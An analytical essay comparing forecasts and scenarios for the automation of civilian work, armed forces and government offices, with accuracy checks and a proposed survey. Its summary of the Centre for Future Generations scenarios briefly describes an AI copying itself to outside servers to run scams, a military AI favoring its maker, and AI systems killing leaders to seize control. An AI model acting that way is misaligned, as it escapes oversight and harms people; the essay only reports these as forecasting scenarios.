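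Erdil used to expect automation to take much longer. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked why it would take another 30 years to automate all remote work, and Erdil confirmed that this meant "literally everything". That implies a date in the mid-2050s. If the two forecasts cover the same work, Erdil's date has moved about fifteen years earlier. The change is larger if full automation in the newer forecast also includes manual jobs.

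Erdil also expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. That is about thirteen years before Erdil's median date for automating everything, so Erdil evidently expects the last jobs to be far harder to automate than the first.

### Up the company pyramid

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes in more detail how companies might replace their staff. A large office-based firm is shaped like a pyramid, with many junior employees at the bottom and a few executives at the top. Drago and Laine expect AI to replace the junior employees first and then work its way up.

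Drago and Laine imagine a company in 2030 that can rent an AI system for $10,000 a year per job. The system is 20% faster and 10% better than any junior employee, and at least 80% cheaper. The company first hires fewer graduates, which saves money without firing anyone, and then stops hiring them. A recession or a bad quarter gives managers an excuse for layoffs, and later systems replace middle and then senior management. Only the top executives are left, and a few boards may replace them too, though Drago and Laine call this step their most speculative.

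Competition drives each step, since a firm that keeps its staff has higher costs than one that automates. Regulation, unions, skeptical managers or a lack of competitors could slow the process. Drago and Laine think robotics is further away than AGI, so they expect office workers to lose their jobs before manual workers do. The fall in employment among young US workers in occupations exposed to AI would fit the first stage.

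The pyramid fits armies and government offices less well. An army's lowest ranks do much of its physical work, so AI might replace staff officers at headquarters before it replaces privates. A benefits office has clerks at the bottom, as a company does, but it lacks the competitors that push companies to automate.

The state therefore changes mainly because its incentives change. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine argue that states will lose their reason to invest in ordinary people once AI does the work. They call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse of oil states. Drago expects societies to be locked into the outcome one to five years after AI that outperforms people at most economic activity becomes widely available.

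One to five years is a short time for a government to change so much. A state that no longer got its tax revenue from wages would still have human soldiers and officials, unless it had automated them too, and their families would be among the people it had stopped caring about. Laws and voters also protect welfare systems. Such a short delay is more plausible if the army and the civil service are automated at about the same time as the economy.

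### Laine's history of the future

Laine has also written a scenario, *A History of the Future, 2025–2040*, in which most competent organizations have stopped hiring technical staff by around 2028. AI systems do AI research at unprecedented speed, but people remain in charge for longer than in *AI 2027*. In the early 2030s, human leaders still make the real strategic decisions in companies and governments, although they rely on enormous amounts of AI work and delegate more each year.

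The main reason is that AI in the story is slow to master long projects with no clear measure of success. Laine also assumes that intelligence soon stops being the main constraint, because AI systems still have to wait for expensive experiments. The blog Astral Codex Ten, as quoted on *L Rudolf L*, a wiki page about Laine, calls the scenario an "extremely slow takeoff" and notes that it assumes alignment will be solved, meaning that AI systems will do what people intend.

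Some readers objected to the slow pace. One thought that AI would learn to handle long projects sooner, and that robot factories would then multiply almost as fast as grass instead of doubling about once a year.

How far apart the domains could be automated depends largely on how quickly the number of robots doubles. Suppose a country starts with 10,000 capable robots and the army gets them first. Seven doublings would bring the total to 1.3 million, about one robot for each active-duty member of the US armed forces, and fourteen would bring it to 160 million, about one for each American worker. If the number doubled every year, soldiers could be replaced about seven years before the last workers. If it doubled every two weeks, the gap would be about three months.

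Governments in the story also keep the AI companies from taking power. Laine expects politicians to recognize a serious threat to their position, and thinks one government has an advantage over several competing companies. People who are no longer needed depend on their leaders' self-image. American leaders think of themselves as lovers of freedom, and the Chinese Communist Party promises that there will always be at least a billion Han Chinese people. Both protections could disappear under different leaders, because neither depends on anyone's ability to strike or disobey.

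### Five futures from the Centre for Future Generations

*Advanced AI* (2025) sets out five scenarios, each with two endings. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote them for policymakers. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how many organizations control it, and they are not ranked by likelihood. Kokotajlo, Lifland and a researcher from Epoch gave feedback on them, so they are not independent of the work described earlier.

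In **The Plateau**, AI progress stalls by late 2026 because developers run out of good data. Companies automate repetitive form-checking, and some governments start running AI models on their own computers. Defense analysts decide that AI won't give either superpower a decisive advantage. In one ending, AI is an ordinary tool by 2029 and most people have had time to adapt. In the other, criminals use freely available models to attack small companies and local governments. Work, armies and government administration are all still far from full automation in 2029. The stall has not happened on schedule, judging by how much OpenAI's agents improved during 2026.

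In the **Big AI** scenario, the economy clearly automates first. A few American companies sell capable AI agents, and by 2028 AI is gradually replacing software engineers, paralegals and people in digital media. In the "Agent Economy" ending, robots enter warehouses, restaurants and shops from early 2028, and AI does about 40% of all cognitive work in the US economy by 2029. Neither the United States nor China starts an all-out arms race, partly because both see how hard it is for government institutions to adopt AI. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a web version of the scenarios, tells this ending differently and omits the 40% figure. In that version, most governments adopt AI slowly in late 2027 and 2028, though a few try out agents in education, healthcare and legal aid.

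In the other ending, "Silicon Blackmail", the European economy depends so heavily on American AI companies by late 2027 that they can threaten to leave if the European Union tightens its rules. The EU backs down in Özcan and colleagues' version, while in the web version it refuses and the companies suspend their services. In both versions the companies gain leverage over a government that still employs its own officials.

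**Diplomacy.** In late 2027 an AI system copies itself to outside servers and starts running scams, and the public outcry pushes governments to cooperate. Office automation continues, and by early 2029 its effects are visible across the economy. The armed forces automate slowly at first. During trials of a system for military logistics and targeting, auditors find that it keeps recommending strategies that favor the company that built it. But in the "Licensed Utopia" ending, the agreements that follow restrict the newest models from 2029 to a few secure data centers, which also serve defense and security agencies. Ordinary customers get limited and very expensive access. These safety rules could therefore let the military catch up with or overtake the economy in automation.

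In the "Arms Race" scenario, the military moves much faster. Intelligence agencies get early access to the best models by mid-2026, and later that year the US president starts a secret project with the leading AI companies. Junior programming jobs start to disappear between late 2026 and early 2027. By mid-2028, human commanders in war games no longer plan operations and only approve simulations. In the "Hot War" ending, China invades Taiwan in August 2028, and both sides have largely automated their command structures by then. In the other ending, a nuclear standoff leads to a truce, and governments restrict commercial AI because they can't tell it apart from military research. These restrictions delay civilian automation even though the technology exists.

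**Take-off.** AI improves itself, and the two leading companies release their systems widely. By early 2028 agents can fully automate many desk jobs, and by November a new model could replace nearly every remote worker. Robot factories open at the end of 2029. Each can make tens of thousands of humanoid robots a month, along with specialized machines for industry and the military. At 50,000 a month, one factory would take just over two years to build a robot for each active-duty member of the US armed forces. By 2030 AI runs whole organizations while human leaders approve its recommendations. In one ending, most of the jobs left in 2032 involve varied physical work or human contact. In the other, AI systems kill dozens of leaders with small drones early that year and take control.

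### The order and the gaps

The years in the table are not always comparable, because some accounts date the use of AI and others date the replacement of people.

| Account | Civilian work | Armed forces | Government offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Barnett | Most jobs before R&D; no date | No date | No date |
| Erdil's 2026 forecast | Full automation, median 2040 | No separate date | No separate date |
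| Drago and Laine | Office jobs from the bottom up; 2030 is only an example | No date | No date |
| Laine's history | Technical hiring ends around 2028 | States stay in control | People still set strategy in the early 2030s |
| The Plateau | Not automated by 2029 | Not automated by 2029 | Some use AI from mid-2026 |
| Big AI | 40% of cognitive work by 2029 in one ending | No date | Most slow to adopt in 2027–28 |
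| Diplomacy | Effects on the whole economy by early 2029 | Access to restricted models from 2029; no date for replacing soldiers | No date |
| Arms Race | Junior programmers from late 2026; no date for most jobs | Command largely automated by August 2028 | No date |
| Take-off | Nearly all remote work automatable by November 2028 | Robots from late 2029; no date for replacing soldiers | No date beyond 2030 for organizations in general |

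Only two rows allow a rough estimate of the gap between civilian and military automation. In Arms Race, about a year and a half passes between the loss of junior programming jobs and the automation of military command. But most civilians could still have jobs when the war starts, so the army automates first if one compares larger parts of each domain. In Take-off, about a year passes between AI that could do nearly all remote work and the first mass-produced military robots.

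The scenarios give the fewest dates for automating government offices. Özcan and colleagues describe in detail what presidents and regulators do about AI, but hardly mention who processes benefit claims. The Centre for Future Generations' numerical projections cover only training compute and the automation of AI research. Big AI explicitly mentions slow adopters, but otherwise the scenarios' main support for the idea that public administration lags is that they leave it out.

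### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect a much slower process. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors at first and took about forty years to redesign their buildings and working methods to benefit fully. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products on it, and adopting those products. AI companies can speed up the first stage, but adoption depends on how fast organizations and laws change, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic transformation to take decades.

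In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier studied about fifty uses of software to predict what individuals will do, including predictions of crime and child abuse that governments use. Nearly all relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. This is good evidence that government administration will automate slowly, at least for decisions that can ruin someone's life. It is less relevant to routine work such as renewing a driving license.

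Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from the essay's argument for slow adoption because they think it needs separate analysis. The Pentagon's slow procurement would fit their argument, but Ukraine's rapid adoption of drones would not. A factory owner could put off electrification for ten years and stay in business, but an army at war may not have that long to adopt a new technology.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) argues that the framework holds unless the trend breaks, for example if AI starts to improve itself. Narayanan argues that even then, no laboratory breakthrough will suddenly put everyone out of work, but that jobs will change radically and people and AI will achieve more together.

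AI companies provide the best evidence from 2026 against slow adoption. At Anthropic, for example, the share of AI research led by the company's own model rose from almost none to about a quarter in six months. A company can run a new model on the computers it already has, so adopting one doesn't require building a new factory. AI's growing role in AI research also bears on Narayanan's exception, since it is at least a step towards self-improvement.

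But AI companies are probably the easiest place to adopt AI. Their employees built the tools, and a failed experiment wastes computing time rather than disrupting someone's benefits. German tax offices, by contrast, have been slow to automate even simple returns with conventional software. The rapid spread of agents through research teams is therefore weak evidence of when a tax office or a hospital will manage without its staff.

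Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but agrees that today's models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn on the job. Patel thinks it is a mistake to assume that a system such as GPT-6 could do all office work. On this view, adoption is slow partly because AI can't yet do some of the work, and better AI could change that. If it did, Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast would fail first in companies, which can adopt a machine that learns like a new employee without waiting for a change in the law.

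## How accurate the forecasts have been and whether they can be combined

By December 2026, enough had happened to check some of the forecasts. Forecasters were far too cautious about mathematics and somewhat too cautious about coding. Their forecasts of how much people would use AI at work were more accurate. Most of their forecasts about robots and driverless cars are for dates still years away.

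Any check made this early is biased because it mostly finds forecasts that underestimated AI. If an event forecast for 2030 has already happened, the forecast was too late, but if it hasn't happened, nobody will know for years whether the forecast was right or too early. Forecasts for dates that have passed, such as the end of 2025, are a fairer test.

### Mathematics

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven open mathematical problems, known as the Millennium Prize Problems. LEAP's median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of them by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. Murphy and colleagues report that the experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving a chance above 81% and another quarter giving one below 30%.

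On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's model. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids and is also one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

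An event with a 20% chance sometimes happens, so the proof alone doesn't show that the experts were wrong. But if they thought the chance was the same in every year from mid-2025 to the end of 2030, they gave it only about a 6% chance of happening by the end of 2026.

The ESPAI respondents were much further off, expecting in 2023 that AI would need about 27 years to solve a long-standing problem of this kind. Their question was stricter than LEAP's, because it required AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans". Alpöge steered the search for the Riemann proof, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof therefore meets LEAP's condition but perhaps not ESPAI's. This hardly changes the result, because AI had solved hundreds of other open problems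 by October, and some of those solutions very probably meet the stricter condition.

AI researchers became slightly more cautious about mathematics as AI improved. In the 2024 ESPAI round, the median date for solving such a problem was about 2054, a few years later than in 2023, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of the 2024 round.

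Forecasts about easier mathematics also underestimated the speed of progress. FrontierMath is a benchmark of problems that might take a doctoral student several days. LEAP's median expert expected AI to score 75% on it by 2030, and only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more. AI reached 94% in September 2026.

### Coding

LEAP's panelists forecast how METR's measure of the length of software tasks AI can complete would change during 2026. When the survey opened on April 20, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already above the public's year-end forecast.

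The same panel's superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, and its experts expected this by 2030. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. If task length doubled every four months, as Kokotajlo assumed in early 2026, AI would have reached eight hours that autumn. METR appears to have published no later result that could confirm or refute this.

Forecasters did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts for the end of 2025 with the scores AI achieved. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. They underestimated AI on two other tests. They expected 60% on a test of simple computer use, where AI scored 72.6%, and their forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking, was 20 percentage points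 too low. The Cybench result matters for forecasts of military cyber operations.

### Robots, driving and the workplace

The ESPAI respondents expected robots to be able to fold laundry and assemble any LEGO set from its instructions by 2033, so the deadline for both forecasts has not passed. Erdil forecast that robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027, which suggests that they could not do so at the time of the forecast.

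The median LEAP expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, and the ESPAI respondents expected truck driving to be automated in the mid-2030s. It is too early to score either forecast.

An older check suggests that AI researchers are not always too cautious. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the 32 milestones from the 2016 survey with what AI could do about seven years later, and concludes that the researchers got the overall pace "just right". AI had recently begun writing high school essays, but it still could not fold laundry.

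One forecast that can already be checked is for AI use at work. Most LEAP panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%. The survey may have caused the error by giving panelists a figure of 2% for late 2024. A revised version of the underlying study implies about 4.1%. Panelists therefore expected AI use to double in roughly a year. If Todd's figure uses the same measure, use grew by only about 40%, so they overestimated growth even though their forecast was too low.

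At that rate, the share would reach 18% in late 2029, about when the median expert expected it. The calculation is rough because the starting point could be anywhere from 1.6% to 6.6%, according to the revised study.

Forecasts about jobs have also failed in the opposite direction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, once expected AI to replace radiologists. He now admits he was wrong, according to *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (Bolt, 2026), an article on the conservative website Townhall. AI has made radiologists more productive without eliminating their jobs. One famous mistake is weak evidence, since people remember it for being wrong, but it shows how a forecaster can be right about progress in AI and wrong about how employers will use it.

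### Which groups came closest

Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests it would have worked well to expect anything they promised in six months to take six to eighteen.

Todd's own forecasts were better than most but also underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and gave it a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by December 2027. One reason the forecasts were too low is that Todd often chose a number halfway between the trend before progress sped up in 2024 and the faster trend after it. Another is the shape of benchmark curves. On a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is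 as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so someone who expects the next step to add another two points will guess far too low.

The table shows some of the forecasts that can be compared with events.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Major open mathematics problem (ESPAI, 2023) | About 2050 | 2026 |
| FrontierMath score (LEAP experts) | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
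| Software task length at 80% success (LEAP experts) | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, annualized (superforecasters) | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work assisted by AI (most LEAP panelists) | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Effects on employment and GDP (most forecasters) | Not yet large | Not yet large |

Todd's ranking of the groups may already be out of date. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP asked the same people twice how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Superforecasters raised their average by 0.39 points, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07. Superforecasters now also expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks two years earlier than experts do. Adjusting superforecasters' current forecasts for their past error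 would be a mistake, because they have already corrected part of it.

### Whether forecasters misjudged capability more than adoption

Over one year, forecasters predicted AI's performance on FrontierMath about as well as its use at work. Overall, they seem to have underestimated what AI can do more than how much it is used, but the biggest errors come from forecasts made many years ahead, while the forecast of workplace use was made less than a year ahead. No long-range forecast of adoption has come due yet, so nobody knows whether those are more accurate than long-range forecasts of capabilities.

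Revenue also complicates the comparison, because it is a kind of adoption (customers have to want the product) and it grew faster than forecasters expected. *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, even though events as a whole had moved more slowly than in the scenario. But revenue doesn't show how many workers the customers replaced. A company can spend heavily on AI and keep all its staff, as the radiologists' employers did.

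There is better evidence that forecasters misjudged some capabilities more than others, and in one case they probably got the order wrong. Grace and colleagues' respondents expected AI to fold laundry and assemble LEGO long before it solved a famous mathematical problem, but mathematics seems to have come first. The comparison is imperfect because ESPAI counts a task as feasible if a leading lab could build the system within a year, and a lab might manage laundry folding if it tried. Still, the forecast gap of about two decades has at least disappeared and has probably reversed.

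The same could happen to armies and government offices. Suppose forecasters expect machines to be able to do most soldiers' work by 2040 and most officials' work by 2045. If both dates are ten years too late, machines will still be able to do the soldiers' work first. But automating officials' work takes mainly software, while much of the soldiers' work also takes robots. If software improves faster than expected, the date for officials could be ten years too late while the date for soldiers is right. Machines could then do most officials' work by 2035, five years before they could do most soldiers' work.

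That would change only the order in which jobs could be automated. If ministries adopted the machines no sooner than forecasters expected, officials would keep their jobs for longer after machines could do them.

### Why two medians do not give an order

Even if the dates were accurate, the order would remain uncertain. Suppose military automation has a median date of 2040 and labor automation a median of 2045, and each date follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of ten years. Each event then has about a two-thirds chance of falling within ten years of its median.

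The order depends on the difference between the two dates, which has an average of five years. How much this difference varies depends on the correlation between the dates, ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always move in step. The probability that the military comes first is

$$P(M<L)=\Phi\left(\frac{2045-2040}{10\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

where *M* and *L* are the dates of military and labor automation, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations above its center. If the dates are independent, the expression in brackets is 5/14.1, or 0.35, and the probability is 64%. If the correlation is 0.9, the expression is 5/4.5, or 1.12, and the probability is 87%. The medians are the same in both cases.

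| | Independent | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Military first | 64% | 87% |
| Military first by more than ten years | 36% | 13% |
| Both within two years of each other | 11% | 19% |

A high correlation therefore makes the order more certain but a long gap less likely. The order matters less if soldiers and workers are likely to lose their leverage at nearly the same time.

Ten years is also a low estimate of the standard deviation. The middle half of the LEAP experts' forecast for AGI, for example, spans 26 years, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 19 years. With a standard deviation of 20 years, the chance that the military is automated first falls to 57% if the dates are independent and to 71% if their correlation is 0.9.

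### What moves the dates together or apart

The strongest reason to expect a positive correlation is that armies, ministries and companies can all use the same models. A model that makes fewer mistakes when reading long documents helps an intelligence analyst, a benefits officer and an insurance clerk. All three domains also need chips, so a shortage would delay automation in each.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, provide evidence that AI improves at many kinds of work at once. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of AI's attempts at more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of occupations. AI mostly improved steadily on many tasks rather than suddenly on a few. Its success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of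 2025. Because the study covers only text, it supports linking the automation of government offices to that of office jobs much better than it supports linking either to the automation of the infantry.

Laws can widen the gaps between the dates when work, armies and government administration are automated. A parliament might require officials to decide benefit claims but let companies automate their own claim decisions. War could speed up automation in the army and slow it elsewhere if the government reserved the best chips and robots for soldiers. But a war that destroyed chip factories could delay automation in all three.

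To check whether a correlation of 0.9 is realistic, we can split each date into a shared part, which depends on AI progress, and a separate delay for each domain. If each date has a standard deviation of ten years, a correlation of 0.9 means that the delays have a standard deviation of only about three years. That seems too small, given how differently German tax offices and the Ukrainian army have adopted new technology. If the delays instead had a standard deviation of seven years, the correlation would be about 0.5, and the probability that the military would be automated first would be 69%.

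The dates when automation becomes feasible should be more closely linked to each other than the dates when it is adopted, because laws and budgets influence adoption more. The order in which machines become able to do the work may therefore be easier to predict than the order in which people are no longer needed.

### Forecasts that cannot be compared directly

Nobody has estimated these correlations for the three domains, and even if someone had, the published dates could not be used in such a formula as they stand. The table lists four of the best-known dates.

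| Source of the date | Event | Feasibility or adoption | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI: 2116 | Machines could do every occupation | Feasibility | AI researchers, 2023 |
| LEAP: 2050 | A system on sale matches strong professionals at most desk work | Mostly feasibility | AI experts, 2026 |
| Metaculus: 2031 | One G-20 country fields a weapon that kills without human approval | Adoption | 17 forecasters, 2025 |
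| *AI 2027*: 2028 to 2029 | The US army no longer needs soldiers | Adoption | Scenario writers, without a probability |

The forecasts are hard to combine mainly because their definitions differ. No two published forecasts cover events of similar size, such as the automation of half of all soldiers' work and half of all civilian work.

A forecast can depend as much on who is asked as on the event. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US adults and Anthropic staff whether AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Of the staff, 91% expected it, compared with 39% of the adults. Over half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers, though some of that difference must come from their different jobs. If one group had forecast the date for armies and the other the date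 for civilian work, much of the gap between the dates would come from the difference in respondents rather than the kind of work. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, researchers who are optimistic about their field may also be more likely to answer surveys.

The scenario *AI 2027* covers work, armies and government administration, and one team wrote it, so its definitions and assumptions are at least consistent. But it describes one order of events without giving a probability for that order. Counting how many scenarios have armies automated first wouldn't provide a reliable probability either, because writers choose stories worth telling and often read each other's work.

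### A survey question about the order

The simplest solution is to ask the same people about all three domains at once. A survey could do this with the draft question below, which asks about dispensability, a subject existing surveys leave out.

> These questions concern three groups in the United States: civilian workers outside government, members of the armed forces, and civilian staff of government offices. A group becomes dispensable in the first year in which nine out of ten of its members could stop work for a whole year, with nobody replacing them, and machines already in place would keep all of the group's work going to the standard of 2025. For each pair of groups, what is the probability that the one listed first becomes dispensable before the other, that the other does so first, and that neither does by the end of 2100? The three probabilities should add up to 100%. If the armed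 forces became dispensable in 2035, by what year would there be a 50% chance that civilian workers outside government were dispensable too? What if the armed forces became dispensable in 2050 instead?

The first part gives the probability of each order without assumptions about bell curves or correlations. Respondents forecast the events themselves, which avoids the mistake LEAP made in an early question by asking what other panelists would say. Respondents who think some groups will never be dispensable can say so without inventing a year.

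The second part measures how closely the dates are linked. Someone who thinks they are independent would give the same year both times. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the median for civilian workers would be about 2040 if the army became dispensable in 2035, and 2054 if that happened in 2050.

The survey should present the three groups of questions in a random order, because earlier questions may have influenced the ESPAI answers. A separate random sample could answer the same questions about when machines *could* do the work, which would show how much of the order comes from technology and how much from adoption. Few people know all three domains well, so the sample should include military officers and civil servants as well as AI researchers and superforecasters, with separate results for each type of respondent.

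Respondents to this question may imagine very different tests, because nobody can directly observe whether an army would survive losing nine-tenths of its soldiers. Their answers may also take decades to check. To show whose judgment deserves weight, the survey could add forecasts that can be checked within two years, such as the share of tax returns a country processes without an official, the number of soldiers a drone unit has per drone it flies, and the share of customer calls companies handle without staff.
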